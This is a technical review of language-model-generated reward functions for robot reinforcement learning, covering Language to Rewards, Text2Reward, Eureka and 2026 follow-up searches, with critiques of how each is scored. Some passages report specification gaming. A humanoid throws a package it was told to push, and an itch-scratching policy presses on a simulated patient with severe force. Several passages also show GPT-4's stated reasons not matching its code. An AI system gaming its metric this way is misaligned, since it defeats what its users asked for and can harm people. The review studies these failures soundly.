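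| Supplying a task metric | People write a success test for each task | The benchmark supplies a test, or people judge videos |
| Watching and correcting | The user comments while the robot moves | The user comments after each training run |

People do much of the preparation only once per robot or environment, so the saving grows with the number of tasks. For example, the five terms for the arm served all eight of its tasks.

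### Comparison with expert rewards

Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on 17 robot-arm tasks from two simulation benchmarks, ManiSkill2 and Meta-World, which come with rewards that experts wrote and tuned. On 13 tasks, agents trained on generated rewards did about as well as agents trained on the expert rewards, or better, in both success rate and learning speed. On four tasks, the agents trained on generated rewards did better on at least one measure. The researchers had chosen the training settings to suit the expert rewards, which makes this result more impressive.

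One of these wins, on opening a cabinet door, came partly because the generated reward left out the expert's final stage, in which the robot steadies the door. Agents learned faster without that stage.

The researchers also asked for six movements that had no expert reward, such as flips by a one-legged hopper. Judging from videos, they counted between 94 and 100 successes in 100 attempts at each movement. The published program for the back flip rewards rotation at the foot joint in either direction and never specifies which way the body should turn. The hopper flipped backwards anyway, so this success may be partly luck.

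Some tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt included an expert's reward for the most similar other task. This usually helped, especially on two of the harder tasks. Xie and colleagues report that the generated reward for moving a cube to a goal worked better than the expert's and differed from it mainly in its weights. They suggest that language models can tune such weights, but the published code points to a simpler explanation.

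| Reward program | Reward for success | Reward for holding the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, lifting a cube | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Generated, moving a cube to a goal | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert, moving a cube to a goal | 5 | 1 |
| Generated, lifting a cube | 5 | 1 |

Each generated program contains the same numbers as the expert's reward for the other task. The model almost certainly copied them from its example, so an expert had still set them.

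### Correcting reward code with comments

In both systems, users can correct a program in ordinary language. Yu and colleagues taught the four-legged robot to moonwalk with four instructions. The first two made it stand upright and freed its front paws. They asked for a moonwalk in the third, and had to explain in the fourth that this means walking backwards while the feet swing as if moving forwards.

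The best evidence on how well such corrections work comes from a follow-up study, *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024). In it, 35 people who were neither researchers nor engineers taught 78 tasks to five kinds of simulated robot. They commented on the robot's behaviour, not its code, and a session failed if seven rounds of feedback weren't enough. The table shows results on 27 tasks that the researchers kept out of the fine-tuning data. The language model was PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023.

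| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on successful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Success after the first instruction | 17.5% | 34.8% |
| Success by the end of the session | 39.4% | 66.3% |
| Later responses that users rated good | 18.1% | 26.5% |
| Average messages in a successful session | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Comments roughly doubled the success rate in both cases, although most individual corrections did not produce what the user had asked for. The median round took only 56 seconds, and users spent most of that time watching the robot.

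A round takes much longer in Text2Reward because the agent has to train again, which took between half an hour and ten hours per task. Xie and colleagues gave the comments themselves, looking only at videos and learning curves. In their main test, the robot had to stack cube A on cube B and let go. After the first training run, it stacked the cube but didn't let go.

The first program already gave a higher reward for letting go, with 5 per step for a released cube resting on the other one and at most 3 for a cube still held there. But a robot that let go too early, with the cube out of place or still moving, got at most 1, which may have taught it to hold on. After the comment "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B", the model changed these values to 10 for a released cube and about 5 for a held one. The robot then succeeded some of the time. The second comment was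 a request for a "denser reward", which few people outside the field would think to make.

Over the two rounds, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% for programs that started from an expert's example, and it rose less for programs written without one. Each result averages only three samples.

Comments can also clear up an ambiguous instruction. When the system was asked to make a four-legged robot lie down, the robot lay upside down. A comment about which way its torso should face corrected this.

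### What a language model can and cannot know

Yu and colleagues argue that language models can write rewards because instructions and reward terms both describe outcomes, such as a robot standing up. Motor commands, such as a torque of 15 newton metres at the hip, depend on the hardware and rarely appear in the models' training text. That text does often describe which part of a faucet to turn and what has to happen first. A model can therefore choose sensible reward terms for a task no robot has yet performed, though the prompts help by listing the available terms or the usual parts of a reward.

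Scales and units are harder to get right. The weights in the faucet program, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, multiply a distance in metres, a yes-or-no value and a joint angle, so they aren't shares of a whole, even though they add up to 1. Keeping a finger 10 cm away from the handle lowers the reward by 0.01 per step, while the largest possible action lowers it by 0.026. The program still worked, but scale matters more in other tasks. In *Text2Touch* (2025), a robot hand rotates objects by touch, and the generated rewards varied so much in size that no single success bonus suited them all. The hand succeeded only after the researchers let the model scale the bonus within its own program.

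Language models do better with quantities that have a physical meaning. The system in *Hey Robot!* (2024) lets the model set a robot's target speed directly, but for weights it has the model rate importance from 0 to 10 and converts the ratings with a formula. Even physical quantities may need a reference point. The prompts in Language to Rewards give the four-legged robot's torso height as about 0.3 m when it stands normally and 0.65 m when it stands upright.

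The model also can't predict which kind of contact will work. When the prompt included an expert's example, GPT-4 wrote a faucet program that rewards turning the handle only while the gripper holds it. Agents did better with the version above, which also rewards pushing the handle from one side.

Real hardware adds limits that the task description may not mention. Yu and colleagues' planner produced movements too violent for a real arm, so they wrote a reward term that penalizes fast motion. With this term added, the arm pushed and grasped objects. Xie and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a real arm, which picked up and stacked cubes. Both groups needed cameras and object-recognition software to supply the positions that their reward code or policies used, and neither reports a success rate for these tests.

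Some preferences remain unstated because people take them for granted. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens a cabinet by the edge of the door, which satisfies the instruction but may damage the furniture.

### Templates or free-form code

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed reward terms make their system more stable but less flexible. For example, it can't change the reward partway through a task, and each type of robot needs a new form. Liang and colleagues removed the first limit in a follow-up by letting the model write several rewards in sequence, with a condition for moving to the next. This lets a two-armed robot lift an apple with one hand and then pass it to the other.

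Free-form code can express stages directly, for example by rewarding height only while the robot holds the cube. To test whether stages matter, Xie and colleagues removed every "if" statement from the experts' rewards, leaving a plain sum of terms as in Language to Rewards. Agents still learned three easier tasks but failed on three harder ones. The researchers don't report retuning the weights afterward, so the test may exaggerate how much stages matter.

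Text2Reward also adapted Language to Rewards as a baseline. The baseline could express only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks because it treats each object as a single point and can't describe, for example, the surface of a chair. It matched Text2Reward on those two tasks. But the baseline trained an agent by reinforcement learning, while Yu and colleagues had designed their rewards for a planner. A planner can search ahead for a way to raise a plain sum of reward terms, while a learning agent may need more guidance at each stage.

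Greater freedom also allows more mistakes. Of 100 programs that Text2Reward generated without examples, 13 failed to run correctly, mostly because they misused a variable or used one that didn't exist. Feeding the error messages back to the model removed nearly all such failures, but a program that runs can still reward the wrong behavior. One published program for opening a cabinet door gives the robot 1 point for every step in which the handle is still, even if the robot has never touched it. Opening the door earns only 0.4 points per radian, and the robot doesn't get the 1 point while the door is moving.

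### One-shot generation in 2025 and 2026

Both systems soon became baselines for later work. Eureka was compared with Language to Rewards, and work on the racing game Gran Turismo 7 used a baseline in the style of Text2Reward. Most newer systems generate free-form Python, but templates remain useful where speed or safety matters. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model turns an instruction for a team of agents into five reward weights in less than 200 milliseconds. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) suggests restricting generated rewards to safe templates and requiring human approval where mistakes could be dangerous.

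Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the reward terms a language model writes but tunes their numbers by Bayesian optimization, which worked better than asking the model to tune them. A growing alternative avoids writing code for each task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, review 114 methods for judging robot behaviour, many of them reusable models that score camera images against an instruction. They tested 27 such models. The best ranked finished attempts well enough to select and filter them, but step-by-step scores followed how long an attempt had run more closely than how much of the task was done.

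One-shot programs still vary widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows eight first drafts for pressing a button in Meta-World, a task Text2Reward also covered. All eight passed the checks for coding errors, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%. Later rounds of revision mostly adjust coefficients, so the first draft largely determines the program's structure.

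Wang and colleagues separated this variation from chance in training on DoorKey, where the standard deviation of the success rate was 47.5 percentage points between programs and 0.3 between training runs. Better prompts can help. Once the first prompt fully described the interface and warned of common faults, revising the programs no longer gave a statistically clear benefit. But the only sure way to tell whether a particular program works is to train an agent on it.

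## Eureka: improving reward programs by training on each one

Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) uses GPT-4 to write a batch of reward programs, trains an agent on each one, and uses the results to write the next batch. It needs no demonstrations, reward templates or examples of expert rewards, but it does need a task metric, written as code, that can score every trained policy.

### The search

One run of the search has five rounds, each with four steps:

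1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the part of the environment's source code that lists the state variables. It then writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
2. PPO trains one policy on each program that runs without errors.
3. The task metric scores the policies, and the program behind the best one wins the round.
4. A script summarizes the winner's training run. In the next round, GPT-4 receives the winning program and this summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

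The summary lists the task metric and every reward component at ten points during training. It can include the components because the prompt requires each program to return them separately as well as their total. The prompt also gives GPT-4 three rules of thumb for reading the summary. GPT-4 should rewrite the whole program if the success rate stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any component that barely changes during training, and scale down any component that is much larger than the others. People therefore contributed general advice on debugging rewards, but none about particular tasks.

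Writing 16 programs at once makes it likely that at least one will run. If half of all programs crashed, the chance that all 16 would crash would be about 1 in 65,000. In every environment tested, at least one program in the first batch ran.

Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, producing 400 candidates in total. They then trained five new policies on the final program and averaged their scores, so the result didn't depend on one lucky training run. Each search took up to a day on eight A100 graphics processors, even with Isaac Gym, a simulator that can speed up learning as much as a thousandfold. Later methods try to find good programs with fewer training runs.

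### Two revisions

One published example comes from a task in which a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible. The winner of the second round was, in simplified form:

```python
def reward(speed, torso_height):
    return exp(speed / 1.0) + exp(torso_height / 1.0)
```

The training summary included these values:

| | Start of training | Halfway | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed component | 1.05 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
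| Posture component | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Task metric | −0.05 | 3.20 | 3.67 |

GPT-4 pointed out that the posture component hardly changed and so had little effect on learning. It revised the scale of both components and added a penalty for large actions:

```python
def reward(speed, torso_height, actions):
    return (exp(speed / 5.0) + exp(torso_height / 10.0)
            - exp(norm(actions) / 5.0))
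```

For a robot running at 5 metres per second with its torso 1.2 metres above the ground, the first program adds 255 to the reward at each step for running 1 m/s faster and 0.35 for raising the torso by 10 cm, a ratio of about 730 to 1. Under the second program, the gains are 0.60 and 0.011, or about 53 to 1. The second program weakened the posture component, even though its flat values were a reason to strengthen it, but weakened the speed component far more. The best score during training rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

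In another published revision, the explanation doesn't match the code at all. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand to a target orientation, and GPT-4 decided to penalize spinning the object too fast:

```python
penalty = exp(-10 * (spin - 5)) if spin > 5 else 0
```

The penalty is almost 1 just above the spin threshold of 5, but it falls to 0.37 at 5.1 and to 0.00005 at 6. An object spinning well above the threshold therefore incurs almost no penalty. The score still rose from 9.29 successes in a row to 10.43. This could be chance, since Eureka trains with each candidate only once and keeps the best of 16. Eureka selects programs by their results, and its search never checks whether the reasons given for a change are correct.

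### Results on 29 tasks

The tests covered 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks come with Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole to opening a cabinet. The other 20 come from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which two robot hands work together, for instance to throw and catch an object or unscrew a bottle cap. Researchers had already written a reward for every task.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, for a total of 24 of 29, or 83%. The paper's abstract says Eureka "outperforms human experts" on 83% of the tasks, but that figure includes ties.

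The abstract also reports an average normalized improvement of 52%. The score behind it is

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where each term is the task metric after training on that reward, and the sparse reward is the metric itself. A score of 1 means that Eureka equalled the human reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few were extreme. One cabinet-opening reward scored 11.98, for example. An average of 1.52 doesn't mean that the robots succeeded 52% more often. Seven or eight tasks at the limit of 3, with all the others equal to the human reward, would give about the same figure.

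On average, the best programs from the first round did worse than the human-written rewards, but the best from later rounds did better.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Giving GPT-4 only the task metric, without the component values | Average score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6% |
| Writing 32 programs at once instead of two rounds of 16 | Worse on both benchmarks |
| Using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | Worse, but still at or above the human rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks |
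| Using Language to Rewards instead of Eureka | Similar on simple tasks, far behind on complex ones |

Removing the component values hurt most on tasks with many state variables. But the benefit may depend on the model and the tasks. In 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested feedback on individual components across nine tasks with a much newer language model and found no clear gain, although summarizing the feedback did help.

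When Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with Language to Rewards, they helped Language to Rewards by building its reward terms from parts of the human rewards where they could. They also put it at a disadvantage by giving all the terms equal weight, whereas the original system came with weights that people had set. Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when both methods had tested the same number of programs.

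During training, most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, especially on harder tasks, and a few correlated negatively. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that Eureka finds new principles of reward design. The difference may be partly a matter of scale, because this kind of correlation measures how close two quantities are to a straight-line relationship, and many generated rewards are exponentials. The cabinet reward that scored 11.98 contains the term exp(20 × opening), which grows from 1 to about 2,400 by the time the drawer is open far enough to count as a success, while the terms for reaching and grasping the handle never exceed 1 each.

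The best-known demonstration is pen spinning, in which a simulated five-fingered hand turns a pen through a repeating series of positions. The researchers used a curriculum, training first on an easier task. They used Eureka to find a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, trained a policy on it, and then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of positions for the trick. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither a policy with only the first stage of training nor one trained on the trick from scratch could complete a single cycle, so the curriculum, which people designed, was essential. The comparison didn't include a hand-written reward with the same curriculum, so it doesn't show that the task was beyond manual reward design, which the paper suggests it was.

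### Starting from a human reward

Eureka can also start from a human-written reward by treating it as the winner of the first round. Ma and colleagues tried this on several two-handed tasks. The result was better than both the human reward and the reward Eureka found from scratch on every task.

The largest published improvement after one round was in a task where one hand holds a kettle and the other a bucket. Let r and l be the total distance of the right and left fingertips from their handles, and d the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket, all in metres. The two programs then amount to:

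```python
def human_reward(r, l, d):
    pour = 0.5 - 2 * d if r < 0.7 and l < 0.7 else 0
    return 1 - r - l + pour

def revised_reward(r, l, d):
    pour = 1 - 2 * d if r < 0.7 and l < 0.7 else 0
    return 5 * pour - 3 * (1 - exp(-0.1 * r)) - 2 * (1 - exp(-0.1 * l))
```

The human reward has a subtle flaw. Its pouring term applies only when both hands are near their handles, and it is negative if the spout is more than 25 cm from the bucket. Bringing the second hand within range while the spout is 40 cm away therefore lowers the reward by 0.3. The training summary fits this explanation, since the left hand's total distance stayed around 0.85 on average, just outside the limit of 0.7. In the revised program, the same move raises the reward by 1. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%, where success means bringing the spout within 5 cm of the bucket, whether or not any water gets in.

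Both programs use the same variables. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. Zhou and Li made a similar argument for leaving the numbers in a sketch blank. The kettle example supports this view, but the benchmark's designers had chosen which positions the code would report, so GPT-4 had little chance to choose the wrong variables.

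The improvement in a second example, a throwing and catching task, has a different source. The human reward depends on both the object's orientation and its distance from the target. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to orientation, but its code halved the weight on orientation and raised the weight on distance by a quarter. The success rate rose from 33% to 64%. The task metric counts only distance, so a reward that puts less weight on orientation has an advantage. The human reward may have scored worse partly because its designers also wanted the object to arrive in the right orientation.

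### Comments in place of a metric

No simple formula captures a natural way of running, so Ma and colleagues replaced the training summary with a person's comments and had GPT-4 write one program per round instead of 16. They first asked for a humanoid that ran as fast as possible, and the resulting policy moved forward in squat jumps. After a comment about this, the robot waddled like a duck, with alternating legs and a low torso. After the next comment, it hopped on one foot. The first three comments required only watching the robot. The person had to read the code to write the fourth, which pointed out that GPT-4 had dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso and asked for it back.

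Twenty students from outside the project then compared videos of the final policy and the policy from Eureka's usual search, shown in random order. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by comments, although it ran more slowly and scored lower on the metric. It had also needed only five programs. The test covers a single pair of policies, so it can't show how reliably comments lead to better behaviour.

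### What "human-level" means

Eureka's comparison with human-written rewards covers only part of the work of specifying a task, although the paper's title calls it "human-level reward design". People supplied the task metric, the state variables and the description. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) objects that Eureka automates the refinement of rewards but can't define good performance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs a metric people can easily define. A later system for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 searches for rewards without such a metric.

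The metric can matter more than the description. The official description of the DoorCloseInward task, which was part of Eureka's input, says that the hands must open a closed door, while the one for DoorOpenInward says that they must close an open door. The metrics match the task names, so a language model that followed either description would write the wrong reward, and only the scores from training could reveal the mistake.

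The comparison also sets the best result of up to 400 training runs against one published human reward per task. Nobody recorded how many attempts the human designers made, though one of their programs still contains several lines of abandoned reward code. The designers also had aims other than the highest possible score. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced the two-handed tasks, explains that they kept the structure of the rewards as uniform as possible and tried to avoid shaping them by hand for each task. These rewards were good enough for a working benchmark, which is a lower standard than the best an expert could do. A fairer test would give an expert the same metric and the same number of training runs.

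The learning settings, on the other hand, favoured the human rewards, because other researchers had tuned PPO's settings for each task to make those rewards work well. Ma and colleagues left the settings unchanged, and Eureka's rewards still did better. But the search tested every candidate with the same settings as the final evaluation, so the chosen rewards may be overfit to them, as many hand-tuned rewards in the Hungry-Thirsty study were. The researchers repeated the search for a humanoid in a different simulator, MuJoCo, where the new reward led to a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official one. This suggests that the method carries over to other environments, but it doesn't show that a finished reward does. A follow-up, DrEureka, tested generated rewards on real robots.

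Ma and colleagues also argue that Eureka's programs are easier for people to read and check than human-written ones. Their example is a task in which two hands push two blocks to separate goals. The generated program is shorter and cleaner than the human one, but it uses the position of only one block and rewards that block for being near both goals, so the second block has no effect on the reward. Clean code makes such an error easier to find, but a person still has to check for it.

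More recent results show that Eureka can beat benchmark rewards with far fewer training runs. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reran Eureka with GPT-5 and a different learning algorithm. On 12 robot-arm tasks, with only 20 candidates per search, policies trained on Eureka's rewards succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 74% for policies trained on the benchmark's hand-written rewards. On four harder tasks with a humanoid robot, the success rate rose from 8% with the hand-written rewards to more than 40% with Eureka's.

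In some of those successes, the robot didn't follow all of the instructions. One task asked the humanoid to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead. The metric measured only whether the package arrived, and the training summary didn't distinguish throwing from pushing. A vision-language model rated how well videos of the four tasks matched their instructions, from 0 to 1. Eureka's policies averaged 0.47, compared with 0.25 for policies trained on hand-written rewards.

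In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched policies from several search methods, including Eureka. Nine policies for walking or crawling earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two judged all nine unnatural. Another policy scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

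## Reward search after Eureka: getting good programs from fewer training runs

A reward search costs far more than the training run it is meant to improve, because it trains policies on many programs, up to 80 in one Eureka search. Training accounts for nearly all of the cost. In *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the language model cost less than 1 yuan per search, while training took between 46 minutes and 12 hours on four graphics processors. Some later methods look for a better program with the same number of runs, and others try to use fewer or shorter runs.

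### Six methods at equal cost

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods under the same conditions on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. The six are among 14 methods that the researchers rewrote as settings of one shared program. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. For every method except CARD, a search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight, usually for 1 million steps each. The researchers repeated each search five or ten times per task to see how much results varied between searches.

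REvolve keeps several separate populations of programs and makes new programs by changing or combining high-scoring ones. It did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest by more than the uncertainty in the results.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices one at a time, and only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward
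- summarizing the feedback
- ranking programs by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation

Keeping a larger population of programs had no clear benefit, and neither did starting each policy from the best earlier one.

Combining simple choices worked better than any published method. The researchers started from Reward Design Agent, which ranks policies by a vision-language model's rating instead of the task metric, and tested 24 variations of it on four tasks. The final version and a copy of it that ranks policies by the benchmark's own reward took the top two places overall. They kept those places when the researchers excluded every task used in development.

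A search with a budget of 16 Eureka programs can write all 16 at once, revise a single program 16 times, or do something in between. These options gave similar results on seven of ten tasks. Writing all 16 at once did worst on the other three, so feedback seems to help mainly when the first drafts don't solve the task.

### Searching a tree of revisions

Eureka revises only the winner of the latest round. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, argue that a weak program may still lead to a good one after further revision. RF-Agent therefore keeps every program in a tree, in which the children of a program are its revisions. To decide what to revise next, it repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

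score + λ × (√(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + rating).

The score reflects the best results in the branch, scaled from 0 to 1. The search has visited this branch n times and its parent N times. The rating is the language model's judgment of how closely the program matches an expert's way of doing the task. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to 0.

Suppose one branch has a score of 1 after 16 visits and another has a score of 0.5 after one visit, with N = 24. Without the rating, their totals at λ = 0.4 are 1.25 and 1.51, so the search picks the less-visited branch. Halfway through, at λ = 0.2, the totals are 1.13 and 1.01, so it picks the higher-scoring branch.

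The language model then writes eight revisions. Two change the program's structure, two change only its numbers, and two borrow parts from other high-scoring programs. One draws on the sequence of revisions that led to the program, and one must differ from existing programs.

With 80 programs per search and GPT-4o as the language model, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 on seven Isaac Gym tasks, compared with 2.00 for Eureka. On this scale, 0 is the score with the sparse reward and 1 is the score with the human-written one. Gao and colleagues also invented two tasks for which the model was unlikely to have seen a reward in training. In one, a four-legged robot had to run to a checkpoint and back, and it succeeded 82% of the time with RF-Agent and 52% with Eureka.

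The Bird's-Eye comparison found no clear advantage for RF-Agent, but it allowed only five rounds instead of the original 11, which limits how far RF-Agent's search tree can grow. In any case, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reduce the number of training runs.

### Keeping good parts and good programs

A revision can lose a useful part of an earlier program. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing reward terms as separate modules, each with a name, a list of inputs and a description of its purpose. In each round, the language model may add, delete, modify or rewrite modules. The reward is a weighted sum of selected modules. If every new version scores well below the best so far, the search returns to the previous set.

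The weights combine the language model's assessment with evidence from training. For each module, MLREF computes the correlation between the module's value and the task score, allowing for a delay. This correlation is a questionable measure of usefulness. A module that keeps a robot upright may be essential from the start but hardly change during training, so its correlation with the score would be low.

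R2E stores whole programs instead. It keeps the best five and gives the language model three roles:

- The Explorer looks for a structure unlike those of the stored programs.
- The Guardian makes cautious changes to the best program.
- The Evolver combines two stored programs and changes the result slightly.

After a first round without roles, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 programs in the second round and none in the fifth. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's programs scored an average of 4.9 and the Guardian's 18.8.

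Chang and colleagues also ran smaller searches, in which R2E did about as well as Eureka or better on two tasks with half the training runs. On the same hand task, R2E scored 20.9 with 40 programs, while Eureka scored 19.2 with 80. On a running task, R2E scored 6.57 and Eureka scored 6.59.

Running more rounds again seemed better than generating more programs in each round. In a task where two hands remove the cap from a pen, five rounds of eight programs led to a success rate of 75%, compared with 65% for three rounds of 16.

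### Spending less on each candidate

CARD, a method from 2025, writes one program per round and checks it before training by using it to score stored trajectories. It skips training if successful attempts don't score higher than failed ones. This could catch the key loop in DoorKey, where a failed attempt can score far higher than a successful one. But the check works only if an earlier agent has produced the loop and there is at least one success for comparison.

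In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD trained only four policies per search and used about a tenth as many environment steps as the other methods. Its results were worse than theirs, but by less than the researchers expected given how much less training it did. The reduction came mainly from training one program per round instead of eight. The study's version of the check could reject programs only on Meta-World tasks, because the other benchmarks had no success signal. A similar check in the same study, which tested whether a reward function scored an expert above a random policy, rejected none of about 600 programs.

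Another way to save steps is to train longer on promising programs than on poor ones. ORSO, from 2024, treats this as a bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Suppose a search has 16 programs and a full training run takes 1 million steps. Full runs on all 16 would take 16 million steps. The search could instead give each program 100,000 steps, which takes 1.6 million, and then divide another 2.4 million mostly among the leaders, for a total of 4 million. This approach may mistake a good reward for a bad one if training on it starts slowly.

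The Bird's-Eye study provides some evidence that shorter training can be enough. Of the 24 variations it tested, 15 used fewer than 14 million steps per search, mostly because they stopped training runs early. Twelve of these 15 matched or exceeded the average success rate of Reward Design Agent, which trains 40 policies for 1 million steps each. Ten of the twelve also used expert demonstrations, which Reward Design Agent doesn't, but the two without demonstrations matched it with a third of the steps. These results come from four tasks, with only three to five searches per task.

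Chain of Uncertain Rewards tries to identify which terms need work. The language model writes several versions of each reward term, and the method compares them as text and by meaning. The uncertainty of a term is

U = 1 − max(text similarity, similarity in meaning).

If the two similarities are 0.6 and 0.9, U is 0.1 and the term has low priority for revision. Mo reports that with this step, reaching a given performance took 20% fewer training iterations. But U measures agreement between versions, so a mistake the model makes every time gets low uncertainty. The method then tunes each term separately, which may miss problems that depend on several terms, such as the key loop.

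A search can also save runs by diagnosing the type of failure before revising the program, as Wang and colleagues did on grid tasks.

### Splitting a task into stages

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid the search. In a single response, GPT-4o divides a task into stages and writes two functions, one that identifies the current stage and one that measures overall progress. The reward is a bonus for success plus potential-based shaping, with progress as the potential. The policy also receives a short description of the current stage, such as "grasp object".

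On two of the harder robot-arm tasks, this method succeeded almost every time, while the methods it was compared with, including Text2Reward, stayed below 15%. Using progress directly as the reward worked much worse, and the agent's return rose while its success rate fell. With that reward, an agent that hovers at a progress of 0.9 collects 0.9 at every step without finishing the task. With shaping and γ = 0.99, hovering earns −0.009 per step. But the published formula doesn't set the potential to zero when an episode ends, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged may not hold in tasks with a time limit.

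Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with Eureka or any other reward search. For seven tasks, they reused Text2Reward's published programs, which GPT-4, an older model, had written. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the newer language model.

### How much of the gain comes from the method

The table compares each method with Eureka as run or reported in the same study. Isaac Gym scores use the same scale as above, and Bi-DexHands scores are success rates.

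| Method | Tasks | Language model | Programs trained | Training per program | Score | Eureka's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent | 7 Isaac Gym | GPT-4o | 80 | Benchmark default | 2.68 | 2.00 |
| MLREF | 7 Isaac Gym | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81 | 3,000 epochs | 3.29 | 2.14 |
| MLREF | 10 Bi-DexHands | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81 | 3,000 epochs | 71% | 66% |
| R2E | 6 Isaac Gym | Qwen3-Max | 80 | Not given | 2.49 | 1.46 |
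| Chain of Uncertain Rewards | 9 Isaac Gym | Not named | Not given | Not given | 5.62 | 2.66 |
| Chain of Uncertain Rewards | 20 Bi-DexHands | Not named | Not given | Not given | 66% | 55% |
| CARD | 15 from Meta-World and MuJoCo | Claude Opus 5 | 4 | 1 million steps | Below the other methods | No single figure |
| Progress reward in stages | Meta-World and ManiSkill | GPT-4o | 1 | Not given | Near 100% on two hard tasks | Not tested |

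A single task, opening a cabinet, accounts for much of the improvement on Isaac Gym. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the human reward opened the cabinet 11% of the time and the sparse reward 4%. Every extra 7 percentage points therefore adds a full point to the task's score, and RF-Agent's success rate of 79% counts as 10.7. Ma and colleagues limited each task to 3 points, but these later averages have no limit. Recalculating them without the cabinet changes the picture:

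| Study and language model | Method | All Isaac Gym tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
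| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

R2E and RF-Agent still lead Eureka in their own studies, though by a smaller margin, but MLREF falls behind it. Of the 17 tasks in the MLREF study, Eureka had the best average on eight, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three.

The choice of language model can matter more than the search method. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised Eureka's average from 0.63 to 2.00, above RF-Agent's 1.70 with the smaller model. Excluding the cabinet task, the switch shrank RF-Agent's lead over Eureka from 0.42 to 0.15. On three tasks, replacing MLREF's language model with GPT-4o cut performance to 41% of the full system's, and removing the stored modules cut it to 73%. The RF-Agent, MLREF, R2E and Bird's-Eye studies control for this by giving competing methods the same model. Mo's paper doesn't name a model, so its large improvement is hard to interpret.

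Choosing the best of many results also makes progress look greater than it is. If 80 programs were equally good and chance varied their success rates with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best would appear about 24 points above average. RF-Agent, MLREF and R2E reduce this problem by training five new policies with the chosen program. However, they choose the program by the same metric they use for the final score, so one that exploits a flaw in the metric keeps its advantage. The Bird's-Eye study uses separate measures for selection and final scoring on some benchmarks. Its best method without access to the task metric ranked second overall, although the researchers had used that metric to choose among the method's 24 variations.

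Training five new policies with one program tests how reliable that program is, but not whether another search would find one as good. With room for 16 stored programs instead of five, R2E's full search scored 3.84 on the running task, while stopping after the first round scored 4.83. Chance probably explains the full search's lower score, because the first round works the same way in both cases and the search never discards its best program. The full search may have had a worse first round, or chosen a program that trained well once and failed later. Only the Bird's-Eye study reports repeated searches for every method it compares. Liu and colleagues ran MLREF three times per task but kept the best result, counting all three runs in its budget.

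### When a search pays for itself

Suppose a search trains 80 policies for 1 million steps each. The reward it finds trains a new agent in 1 million steps, while a hand-written reward needs 2 million. The search costs 80 million steps and each use saves 1 million, so it pays for itself after 80 uses. In general,

uses needed = steps spent on the search / steps saved per use.

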